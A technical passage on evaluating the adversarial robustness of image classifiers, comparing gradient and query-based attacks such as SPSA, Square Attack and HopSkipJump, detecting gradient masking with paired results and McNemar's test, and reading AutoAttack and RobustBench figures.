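This model had no defence, and its true robust accuracy on these images was 0%. The 29% robust accuracy measured under SPSA with 256 probes per step is therefore entirely due to the search failing, even though the attack could use up to 153,600 queries per image. ZOO did worse, probably in part because at 256 values per step it can reach at most 76,800 of the image's 150,528 values in 300 steps.

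If a query attack fails with few queries, that is almost no evidence that the gradients are sound, because some models take far more queries to attack than others. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, SPSA reduced accuracy to below 5% with only 2,048 queries per image. An evaluator can test the attack's settings on an undefended model that takes images of the same size. If the attack doesn't bring that model's accuracy close to 0%, its failure on the defended model is uninformative. Even if it does, the defended model may need a longer search, so the evaluator should double the number of queries on that model and check whether the attack succeeds on more images.

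If a query attack finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, the example is equally valid whether the attack used 200 queries or a million.

### The 2018 results with SPSA and other attacks

Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences. Adversarial training held up against SPSA as well as PGD, but the other four lost almost all their apparent robustness. Query attacks broke only two of those four:

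| Defence | Original kind of attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Transfer from the undefended network | 75% | SPSA | under 10% |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | Transfer from the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Transfer from 21 fixed versions of the model | 36% | Gradient descent on the average loss | under 1% |
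| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | Transfer from the undefended network | 75% | PGD through the full defence | 0% |

The budget was 8/255 for PixelDefend and 2/255 for the others. The accuracies in the third column come from rerunning the original evaluations under common conditions, so they differ slightly from the published figures.

In all four rows, the weaker attack was a transfer attack. It did not use the defended model's gradients, so its failure is only weak evidence about them. The inventors of the guided denoiser, a network that cleans up images before classification, had called their evaluation "white-box", although it used only the undefended classifier's gradients.

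Random resizing and padding is a less clear-cut case because the original attack followed gradients. However, it averaged them over only 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Uesato and colleagues broke the defence with a gradient attack that sampled a new combination at every step, so they did not need a query attack.

When a query attack beats a gradient attack on the same defended model, the model's gradients are probably masked. Only PixelDefend comes close to showing this pattern. Its inventors tried a gradient attack on the full defence as well as a transfer attack. Uesato and colleagues describe the transfer attack as the strongest in the original evaluation, which implies that the gradient attack did no better. SPSA, a query attack, did far better than either, and Uesato and colleagues attributed the difference to PixelDefend's vanishing gradients.

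Uesato and colleagues tested their own gradient-based version of PixelDefend, so they caution that exact values may differ. They also used only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other defences, because PixelDefend optimises every image before classifying it and SPSA submits thousands of images per step. They thought a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

### Square Attack's random search

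Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient. It makes a random change to the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose at random whether to set the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ relative to the original image.
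3. Clip the result to the range of valid pixel values and query the model.
4. Keep the new image if it lowers $J$, the same difference of scores that SPSA minimises. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

The only setting specific to the attack is $p$, the share of the image that the first squares cover. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 0.05 in their main $\ell_\infty$ tests and halved it eight times over 10,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the squares start at 7 by 7 pixels and shrink to single pixels within 2,000 queries. On a 224-by-224 image, they start at 50 by 50 and end at 3 by 3.

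Large squares work well against image classifiers because most of them begin with convolutional filters, which combine the values in small patches. A change with the same sign across a whole patch can alter a filter's output more than scattered changes that partly cancel out. On an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of pixels at random positions and with random signs.

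The $\ell_2$ version has to move the perturbation around, because a large change in one place leaves less budget for the rest of the image. At each step, it removes the change from one randomly chosen window and uses the freed budget to strengthen the change in another. This tends to concentrate large changes in a few places, which an attack must do to switch on the threshold filters in the MNIST models.

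Square Attack is less sensitive to masked gradients than SPSA because each proposal moves pixels across their whole permitted range, and flat steps and misleading local slopes matter less at that distance. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that add penalties on the logits during training. On MNIST, a single run of PGD left these models with 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy respectively. Researchers had previously broken them only by restarting PGD up to 10,000 times, which left 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries left 6.1% and 2.6%.

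Square Attack's default settings are not always enough. For two adversarially trained MNIST models, Andriushchenko and colleagues raised $p$ to 0.8 and ran the attack 50 times per image with 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries per image. This left 88.25% accuracy on one model, close to the 88.13% under the best white-box attack at the time. On the other, it left 92.58%, below the 93.33% under the previous best attack. If a model seems robust, an evaluator should therefore try several values of $p$ and several random seeds before concluding that Square Attack has failed.

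Like other score-based attacks, Square Attack can stall when the model's probabilities round to 1 and 0, so the evaluator should give it the logits where possible.

### HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack

HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack are decision-based attacks that start from an image the model already gets wrong. At each step, the Boundary Attack proposes a random move that reduces the distance to the original image, and keeps the move only if the model is still wrong.

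Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noted that the discarded moves contain useful information, because they show in which directions the model becomes right again. HopSkipJump uses all its probes to estimate the direction of the decision boundary, the surface that separates the correct label from the wrong ones:

1. Mix the original image with random noise, and increase the share of noise until the model makes an error.
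2. Use a binary search between this image and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Query $B$ nearby points in random directions $u_b$. Record $\phi_b = 1$ if the model is still wrong and $\phi_b = -1$ if it is right. Estimate the direction that leads away from the correct label as
$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar{\phi})\,u_b ,$$
where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of the recorded values.
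4. Move in that direction. If the model is right at the new point, halve the step until it is wrong again.
5. Return to the binary search, which now usually ends closer to the original image.

The binary search stops slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, so more probes return a wrong label than a right one. This imbalance is unrelated to the direction being estimated, and subtracting $\bar{\phi}$ reduces noise by correcting for it.

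A label gives less information than a difference of scores, so the attack needs about 1.6 times as many probes as SPSA to reach the same cosine if the boundary is flat and the starting point lies exactly on it. However, each probe takes one query instead of two. The first round uses 100 probes, which gives a cosine of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. The number of probes per round grows in proportion to the square root of the round number, so 25,000 queries are enough for about 50 rounds.

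The attack minimises the size of the change and has no fixed budget. The evaluator counts an image as broken if the final change is within $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues reported these median $\ell_\infty$ distances for undefended ResNet classifiers:

| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
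| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack would fail on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, even though the model has no defence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boundary Attack because its inventors designed it for the $\ell_2$ norm. HopSkipJump also produced smaller changes than the Boundary Attack under $\ell_2$, but the gap narrowed with more queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving after 25,000 queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* also includes tests on defended MNIST models. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, HopSkipJump did better in those tests than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries.

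HopSkipJump relies on the boundary being smooth at the scale of its probes, which are very short. Their length is the current distance from the original divided by $d$, or about 0.00065 for a CIFAR-10 image at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2. If a defence makes the boundary jagged at this scale, the estimated direction may be as misleading as a gradient. The Boundary Attack does not estimate a direction, so it can be a useful second choice even though it needs more queries.

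### Which attacks to run

The table compares these attacks with ZOO, NES and RayS. RayS is a label-only attack for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. It tries patterns of plus and minus signs and measures how far the image must move along each one before the label changes. Random choices at test time can defeat every attack in the table, so the last column lists only other obstacles.

| Attack | Output needed | Queries | Other obstacles |
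|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 2 per input value; 301,056 to measure a whole ImageNet image | Rounded or saturated scores; a loss that is hard to descend |
| NES | Scores; variants need only the top scores or the label | 2 per probe | Rounded or saturated scores |
| SPSA | Scores | 2 per probe; 16,384 per step in the 2018 tests | Rounded or saturated scores; many settings to tune |
| Square Attack | Scores | 1 per proposal; often 5,000 to 20,000 per run | Rounded or saturated scores |
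| Boundary Attack | Label | Often 20,000 or more | Too few queries to converge |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 1,000 to 25,000 in the original tests | A boundary that is jagged at a small scale |
| RayS | Label | 1 for most patterns, plus a binary search for each improvement | Adversarial examples away from the patterns it tries |

Carlini and colleagues recommend running at least one score-based and one decision-based attack. The two kinds fail for different reasons. Score-based attacks usually need fewer queries than decision-based ones, but a defence can disable them, intentionally or not, by rounding its scores. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, which a defence must always return, so it has fewer ways to interfere with them.

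The choice of gradient-free optimiser seems to matter, at least with the number of queries evaluators can realistically run. Uesato and colleagues thought it was relatively unimportant, but their own results for ZOO and the later MNIST results suggest otherwise. Square Attack and HopSkipJump are a reasonable pair to start with. SPSA is worth adding if both fail, because it combines information from the whole image and its estimate can be improved by adding probes.

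The running time depends mainly on how fast the defended model is. Suppose it classifies 10,000 images per second and the evaluator has 1,000 test images. If no attack succeeds, 10,000 queries of Square Attack per image take about 17 minutes, 25,000 queries of HopSkipJump per image take about 42 minutes, and SPSA with the 2018 settings takes nearly two days. If the defence is 100 times slower, SPSA takes about half a year. The evaluator can save time by first attacking the images on which the gradient attack failed, since only those can become query-only successes.

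### When transfer attacks and random sampling help

A transfer attack needs neither the gradients nor the scores of the defended model. It is most useful when the defence is too slow for thousands of queries or when randomness makes query attacks unreliable. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack can be improved.

Carlini and colleagues advise building the adversarial examples on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, trained on the same data. The same network without its defence is a good starting point. They also recommend trying an adversarially trained model as the source, and building examples that fool several source models at once. The examples should make the source model highly confident in the wrong label, because examples that barely cross its decision boundary are less likely to fool other models.

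A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, as with the guided denoiser. Accuracy under transfer can lie anywhere between zero and the accuracy on clean images, depending on how similar the source and target models are.

Random sampling is simpler still. The evaluator draws random points within the budget and checks the label of each. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying this on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples per image. They start with large changes to the image and, after each success, try only smaller ones. If random sampling finds an adversarial example that the other attacks missed, something is wrong with those attacks.

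Random sampling works only if adversarial examples fill a large enough part of the permitted region. If one point in 100,000 is adversarial, 300,000 samples have a 95% chance of finding one. When adversarial examples are much rarer than that, a failed search is almost no evidence of robustness.

Random sampling is also a baseline for judging other attacks. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modified defended models so that every tested image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example. They compared the attack under test with about the same number of random samples. For one defence, random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so a good result on that test was little evidence that the attack was strong. An evaluator can make the same comparison for a query attack. The attack's search adds nothing if it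 breaks no more images than random sampling with the same number of queries.

### A gradient-free attack that uses the weights

Not every gradient-free attack is a query attack. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes a white-box attack that uses the model's weights but doesn't follow the gradient of a loss. It applies to networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

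Such a network divides the space of images into a huge number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. Finding the smallest change that causes an error within one region is therefore a convex problem, which standard methods can solve. Solving it in every region would give the exact answer for the whole network, but there are too many regions. The attack starts from an image that the model assigns to another class and moves it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. It then samples random points near the best adversarial example so far, solves the problem in the region around each point, and keeps any improvement. On MNIST, it checked up to 500 regions from each of five starting points.

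Croce and colleagues compared it with established gradient attacks under $\ell_2$ budgets, on an MNIST model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table uses gradients to search for the smallest change that causes an error.

| $\ell_2$ budget | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
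| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0% |

At a budget of 2.0, even PGD with 10,000 starting points overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 points. The problem was much smaller on other models. On an MNIST model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, accuracy at the same budget was 67.2% under PGD and 68.0% under the new attack. On two large CIFAR-10 networks, the new attack and PGD with 1,000 starts always came within 3 points of each other. The established attacks therefore failed badly only on certain combinations of training and test norm.

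The attack uses information that a query attack does not have, so this result does not count as a query attack outperforming gradient attacks. It does show in another way that the gradient attacks missed many adversarial examples. The attack is also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU, compared with 55 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 18 for PGD at a single budget.

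## Reading the two results side by side

The accuracies under the two attacks don't show whether the attacks broke the same images. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 390 of 1,000 images and a query attack breaks 360, so the accuracies are 61% and 64%. If all 360 are among the 390, the query attack broke no additional images, and robust accuracy is at most 61%. If the two sets don't overlap, the attacks together broke 750 images, and robust accuracy is at most 25%.

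### The paired table

To see the overlap, the evaluator sorts the images into four groups: those broken by both attacks, only by the gradient attack, only by the query attack, or by neither. In the two invented cases below, the model classifies all 1,000 images correctly before any attack.

| Healthy case (invented) | Query attack succeeds | Query attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack succeeds | 345 | 45 | 390 |
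| Gradient attack fails | 15 | 595 | 610 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

| Suspect case (invented) | Query attack succeeds | Query attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack succeeds | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Gradient attack fails | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

In the healthy case, accuracy is 61% under the gradient attack and 64% under the query attack. In the suspect case, it is 80% and 67%, the figures that "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" reports for white-box and transfer attacks.

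The lower left cell shows the number of images that only the query attack broke. In the healthy case, the gradient attack missed 15 of the 360 images that the query attack broke, or 4%. In the suspect case, it missed 150 of 330, or 45%. The query attack uses less information about the model, so missing nearly half of the images it broke indicates a serious problem with the gradient attack, whatever the cause.

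If the test set includes images the model misclassifies even without an attack, they belong in the upper left cell. They lower both accuracies equally and don't affect the number of query-only successes.

### Accuracy under the best attack for each image

The result to report is the accuracy that remains when the attacker may use whichever attack works on each image:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{g,q}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[f(g(x_i)) = y_i\big],\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(q(x_i)) = y_i\big]\Big).$$

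Here $g(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the images that the gradient and query attacks return. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies both attacked versions correctly. The resulting accuracy is 59.5% in the healthy case and 65% in the suspect case. Both figures are lower than the accuracy under either attack alone but are still upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

Averaging the two accuracies would give 62.5% in the healthy case and 73.5% in the other, which is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks at random. Adding a weak attack also raises the average. A third attack that broke nothing would raise it to 75% in the healthy case, while the per-image result would stay at 59.5%. In *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that describes the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC,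 an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the difference between two attacks is larger than the choice of test images could easily explain. It ignores the images on which the attacks agree. If the attacks were equally strong, each remaining image would be equally likely to fall into either of the other two groups, like a coin toss. With $b$ images broken only by the gradient attack and $c$ broken only by the query attack, the test statistic is

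$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the attacks were equally strong. When $b + c$ is below about 25, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead.

In the healthy case, the statistic is $(45-15)^2/60 = 15$, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 0.0001. In the suspect case, the statistic is $(20-150)^2/170 = 99.4$, and the probability is negligible. Both differences are statistically significant, but the gradient attack is stronger in the healthy case and the query attack is stronger in the suspect case.

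Pairing the results makes the test much more sensitive. If the evaluator treated the two accuracies from the healthy case as results from separate sets of images, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and would not be significant. The paired standard error is about 0.8 points, because most images are equally easy or hard for both attacks.

The test doesn't show whether the gradient attack missed any adversarial examples. If each attack broke 80 images that the other missed, the statistic would be 0, yet the gradient attack would have missed 80 adversarial examples. If the gradient attack alone broke 2 images and the query attack alone broke 8, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.11. The difference would not be significant, but the gradient attack would still have missed 8 adversarial examples.

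With a large test set, even trivial differences become statistically significant. On 10,000 images, 260 query-only successes and 200 gradient-only successes give a statistic of 7.8 and a p-value of about 0.005, although the accuracies differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

A statistically significant advantage for the query attack does not show that gradients are masked, because a badly chosen step size in the gradient attack can produce the same table. The significance calculation also treats the outcomes of one run as fixed, although another run with different random starts would move some images between cells.

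### A model on which the two attacks agreed

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, report a comparison that looks much like the healthy case. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on adversarial examples, many of them made from unlabelled images collected from the web. They then checked their most robust model for masked gradients at a budget of 8/255:

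| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Gradient attack, 20 steps | 63.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 20 random starts | 61.1% |
| SPSA, 8,192 probes per step, 40 steps | 64.9% |
| MultiTargeted, 200 steps, 20 random starts per class | 56.3% |

SPSA, the query attack, did 3.8 points worse than PGD. Uesato and colleagues also plotted each image as a point, with its final loss under PGD on one axis and its final loss under SPSA on the other. The loss was the logit margin with its sign reversed, as in the 2018 tests, so it is negative when the model makes an error. Most points lay close to the diagonal, meaning the two attacks ended at similar losses. SPSA reached a lower loss than PGD on relatively few images.

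You can read the paired table from a plot like this. A query-only success is a point with a positive loss under PGD and a negative loss under SPSA. A point on SPSA's side of the diagonal is not a query-only success if both attacks succeeded or both failed. Very low losses are not comparable between the two attacks, because SPSA stopped once the loss fell below −3 while PGD continued.

Uesato and colleagues took the agreement as additional evidence against masked gradients. But PGD had overestimated the model's robustness, since MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that targets each class in turn, lowered accuracy by another 4.8 points. More computation does not explain this drop, because untargeted PGD did slightly worse with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps than with 20 starts of 200 steps. SPSA did not reveal the 4.8-point gap either. Two attacks that minimise the same loss can get stuck at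 the same poor solution, so agreement between attacks is more convincing if they use different losses.

They also examined images that MultiTargeted broke and PGD did not. On four of these, the loss varied smoothly around the image, which they called weak evidence against masking. But when they repeated PGD from different random starts, the final loss on two images differed clearly between starts, whereas on randomly chosen images it barely changed. They considered this evidence of masking on some images. A model can therefore have useful gradients on most of the test set but poor ones on a small part.

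### Gaps in published results

Published tables rarely include the paired results, but readers can sometimes recover part of them. AutoAttack's combined accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under all four of its attacks, which are Square Attack and three white-box attacks. Subtracting it from the accuracy under Square Attack gives exactly the share of images that only white-box attacks broke. Subtracting it from the accuracy under the best single white-box attack gives an upper limit on the share that only Square Attack broke, because the other two white-box attacks may have broken some of those images.

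The table applies this to results from the 2020 tests of AutoAttack and to the two TRADES runs of Li and colleagues. The last two columns are percentages of the test set, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Best white-box attack | Square Attack | All four attacks | White-box only | Query-only, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 9.1 | 0.2 |
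| Training with unlabelled images, CIFAR-10 | 56.3% | 66.4% | 56.0% | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 39.8 | 2.2 |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| TRADES, regular run, CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 24.3% | 20.3% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| TRADES, unstable run, CIFAR-100 | 18.9% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial training with PGD, MNIST | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
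| Control of level sets, MNIST | 94.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The second row is the model from the 2019 comparison. On this model and on the ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Square Attack is 9 to 10 points behind the best white-box attack and adds almost nothing to the combined result. On k-WTA and the unstable TRADES run, Square Attack breaks almost all the images that the white-box attacks break, and many others.

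The difference between the two accuracies can be misleading. On the bilateral model, Square Attack trails the gradient attack by 38 points, yet up to 2.2% of the images could still be ones where only Square Attack succeeds.

The MNIST rows are harder to interpret. Square Attack breaks nearly every image that the white-box attacks break, and it may break another 2% to 3% of the test set. On the PGD-trained model, the white-box attacks could do better. AutoAttack's PGD variant left 89.8% accuracy when run untargeted from five random starts, and the best white-box result known in 2019 was 88.1%, slightly below AutoAttack's combined figure. The gap on this model therefore came at least partly from using too weak a gradient attack. Until someone runs a stronger one, a 2-point gap could reflect either a weak gradient attack or mild masking.

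### AutoAttack's warning and RobustBench practice

AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level its white-box attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added this check because of k-WTA, where Square Attack improved on the white-box attacks by more than 10 points. According to the news section of its repository, AutoAttack gained automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

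The warning depends on the number of query-only successes, not on the difference between two overall accuracies. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Square Attack runs last, so every image it breaks is a query-only success. The threshold for the warning is 20 such images out of 10,000, or 2 out of 1,000. Running the attacks in this order saves time, but it leaves the gradient-only cell of the paired table empty, because Square Attack never tries the images that the earlier attacks broke. To fill in the whole table, an evaluator has to run Square Attack separately on all the images.

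By this standard, even the invented healthy case would trigger a warning if its gradient attack represented AutoAttack's three white-box attacks. Its 15 query-only successes are 1.5% of the images, more than seven times the threshold. The warning means that the reported accuracy may be too high and that someone should try attacks designed for the particular defence, but it does not mean that the gradients are masked.

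For k-WTA, Croce and colleagues followed up by running the same Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. When a query attack lowers accuracy more than a gradient attack does, its result may also be far above the true robust accuracy, because the first run may have missed many of the errors.

Of the 101 leaderboard entries for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets in 2021, only k-WTA was flagged. That low rate is weak evidence about defences in general, because the leaderboard excluded models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices and models that run an optimisation loop for every input. It excluded them because these designs often defeat gradient attacks without adding much robustness. AutoAttack warns the user when a model breaks one of these restrictions.

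Gradients can be masked even when no warning appears. If Square Attack already fails against a model, adding a rounding step to the model can make the gradient attacks fail too. No attack then succeeds, so no warning appears.

The RobustBench leaderboard still has a separate column for evaluations that AutoAttack flags as potentially unreliable. Its documentation says that the figure of interest is the best known accuracy, not the accuracy under AutoAttack. It describes AutoAttack and attacks adapted to a specific defence as complementary, and especially encourages outside evaluations of flagged models.

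The difference between the two figures affects the ranking. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed MeanSparse, which adds a sparsifying operation to a model after adversarial training, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the model ranked first. MeanSparse ranked second because its best known accuracy was 73.10%, found by a gradient attack that used a smooth approximation of the added operation (BPDA). On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the same change to the attack lowered MeanSparse from 44.78% to 42.25%, which again put it second. AutoAttack's figures already included Square Attack, so the query attack had missed more than 2% of the images in both cases.

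### Paired results for randomised models

If a model is randomized, an image can end up in the wrong cell by chance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present a modified version of AutoAttack called *AutoAttackFix*, point out that the original counts an attack as successful or not based on a single evaluation and ignores how much the output varies.

Suppose that both attacks fail on 600 of the images, but the model's randomness gives each returned image a 5% chance of being mislabelled. Classifying each returned image once would produce about 28 false query-only successes and about 28 false gradient-only successes, which would look like a modest disagreement between the attacks. If the evaluator instead classifies each returned image ten times and counts a success only when the model is wrong at least six times, false successes at this error rate almost disappear. The evaluator has to apply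 the same rule to both attacks, or the comparison will favour the one with the looser rule.

### How large a gap should cause concern

No one has established how far a query attack must outperform a gradient attack to show that gradients are masked. AutoAttack's 0.2-point limit and the 8-point gap that Li and colleagues used to sort TRADES runs don't carry over to other pairs of attacks. AutoAttack's limit applies to successes that only the query attack achieves, while the 8-point gap is the difference between overall accuracy under a weak gradient attack and under another attack.

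Even when the gradients are useful, the query attack often succeeds on a few images where the gradient attack fails. The gradient attack may have started from an unlucky point, or both attacks may have ended near the decision boundary, with only the query attack crossing it. In the 2018 tests of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on 0.2% of the images. The evaluator should still count these images against the model's robust accuracy.

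Running the gradient attack again, with new random starts and the same settings, helps to show how many new successes to expect from a repeat attempt. If the second run in the healthy case breaks 12 images that the first run missed, the query attack's 15 are about what any other attempt would add. If the second run in the suspect case also adds 12, the query attack's 150 are far more than unlucky random starts can explain, so the gradient attack has failed systematically, because of either its settings or the model's gradients.

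It also helps to compare the two attacks' final losses. Suppose only the query attack succeeds on two images, where the loss starts at 2.0 and must fall below 0. If the gradient attack reached 0.1 on the first image and the query attack reached −0.1, the gradient attack was working and narrowly missed. If the gradient attack was still at 2.0 on the second image when the query attack reached −1.5, the gradient attack made no progress. A few cases like the second deserve more attention than a larger number like the first.

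It also matters which classes the query-only successes fall in. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 in each class, 15 query-only successes spread over all ten classes are a minor problem, but if all 15 are in one class, the gradient attack missed adversarial examples for 15% of that class's images. Gradients can fail on one class alone, as they did for one of the ballot classifiers.

Small test sets limit what the evaluator can conclude from a low count. With 15 query-only successes among 1,000 images, the rate over all similar images is probably between 0.8% and 2.5%. With none among 1,000, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and with none among 100, it could be as high as about 3%. These ranges apply only to the query attack the evaluator ran, so a stronger one could succeed on more images.

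## Finding the cause and repairing the gradient attack when the query attack wins

When a query attack breaks many images that a gradient attack missed, the evaluator needs to find out why and then run a better gradient attack. Adding the query attack's successes to the total is not enough, because the query attack may also have missed most of the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues advise asking why a defence might stop existing attacks from working well, then adapting the attack accordingly.

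### Examining the query-only successes

A mistake in the comparison is the easiest explanation to rule out. For each image where only the query attack succeeded, the evaluator reloads the saved adversarial example and rechecks the perturbation budget and the model's label with the same code that checked the gradient attack. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator also drops images that the model only occasionally gets wrong.

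For the images that remain, the evaluator plots the gradient attack's loss at each step. If the loss never changes, the gradients are probably zero. If it rises steadily and stops just short of an error, the attack may have run for too few steps or reached a local peak. If it jumps up and down, the step size may be too large, the model may be random, or the loss may be jagged.

The perturbations can also help identify the cause. On the MNIST models with threshold filters, for example, successful $\ell_2$ attacks had to change some pixels by a large amount. If the query attack makes large changes to a few pixels while PGD makes small changes to many, a threshold filter is a plausible cause.

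### Starting PGD from the query attack's solution

Let $x_q$ be an adversarial example that only the query attack found. The evaluator can start PGD at $x_q$, with a small step size and the original budget, and record the logit margin at every step. The margin is positive while the model is wrong, and PGD tries to increase it. There are three likely outcomes:

- The margin rises and the image stays adversarial. The gradients are useful near $x_q$, so PGD's difficulty was in getting there. More steps, other starting points or another loss may be enough, although the gradients near the original image may still be masked.
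- The image does not move. The gradient at $x_q$ is zero.
- The margin falls and the model returns to the correct label. PGD may have overshot, so the evaluator repeats the test with a much smaller step size. If the margin still falls, the gradient is wrong or describes the loss only over a tiny distance.

This test is only a diagnosis. Its successes don't count towards the gradient attack's result, because the query attack supplied the adversarial examples.

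The straight line from the original image $x$ to $x_q$ allows a further check. If the loss has no jumps and the code computes its gradients correctly, then

$$L(x_q) - L(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla L\big(x + s(x_q - x)\big)\cdot (x_q - x)\, ds .$$

To estimate the right-hand side, the evaluator computes the gradient at several hundred evenly spaced points on the line, multiplies each one by $x_q - x$, and averages the results. Suppose the loss rises from 0.2 to 2.4 along the line. If the average is close to 2.2, the gradients account for the whole rise. If it is close to 0, either the loss rises in jumps, the sample missed short, steep stretches where the loss rises, or the code computes the gradients wrongly. On the staircase loss, every derivative is 0 even though the loss rises from 0.5 at $x = 0.52$ to 0.6 at $x = 0.62$. For a randomised model, the evaluator has to hold the random choices constant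 along the line.

### Narrowing down the cause

Next, the evaluator tries more steps, more random starts and a different loss, one change at a time. If one of these closes the gap, the original attack was badly run and the model's gradients need no further explanation. The exception is when the original loss failed because of saturated probabilities, which is a form of gradient masking.

If the gap remains, the evaluator switches off the defence's components, such as a noise filter, a random layer or an unusual activation function, one at a time and reruns both attacks after each change. Removing a component often weakens the model, so a more successful gradient attack is weak evidence that the component masked the gradients unless the attack also catches up with the query attack. When two components mask the gradients, removing only one may have no visible effect. The evaluator can then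 remove all the components and add them back one at a time.

A separate test for randomness is to use the same random seed for every forward and backward pass. If PGD breaks the model with the seed fixed, but its adversarial examples fail under fresh random choices, the attack needs to average over those choices. If PGD fails even with the seed fixed, randomness is not the only problem.

The evaluator also needs to check the gradients, by counting the entries that are exactly zero, infinite or "not a number" and by computing the gradient twice at the same point. On a deterministic model, the two results should agree almost exactly. If the signs agree for only about half of the entries, the two gradients are no more alike than two random patterns. The evaluator can find where the gradient first becomes zero or infinite by tracing it backwards from the loss, layer by layer.

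| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, restarts or a smaller step size close the gap | Badly run attack | Keep the new settings |
| The gradient is already zero at the logits | Saturated probabilities | A loss computed from the logits |
| The gradient becomes zero at one component | Rounding or another step without a useful derivative | BPDA |
| The gradient changes between runs but is stable with a fixed seed | Random choices | EOT |
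| The gradient becomes huge, infinite or "not a number" | Division by a number near zero, or a long loop | Stabilise the calculation, reparameterize, or use BPDA |
| Gradients are stable but disagree with measured slopes | Coding error, or a loss that is jagged at small distances | Correct the code, or average gradients over nearby points |

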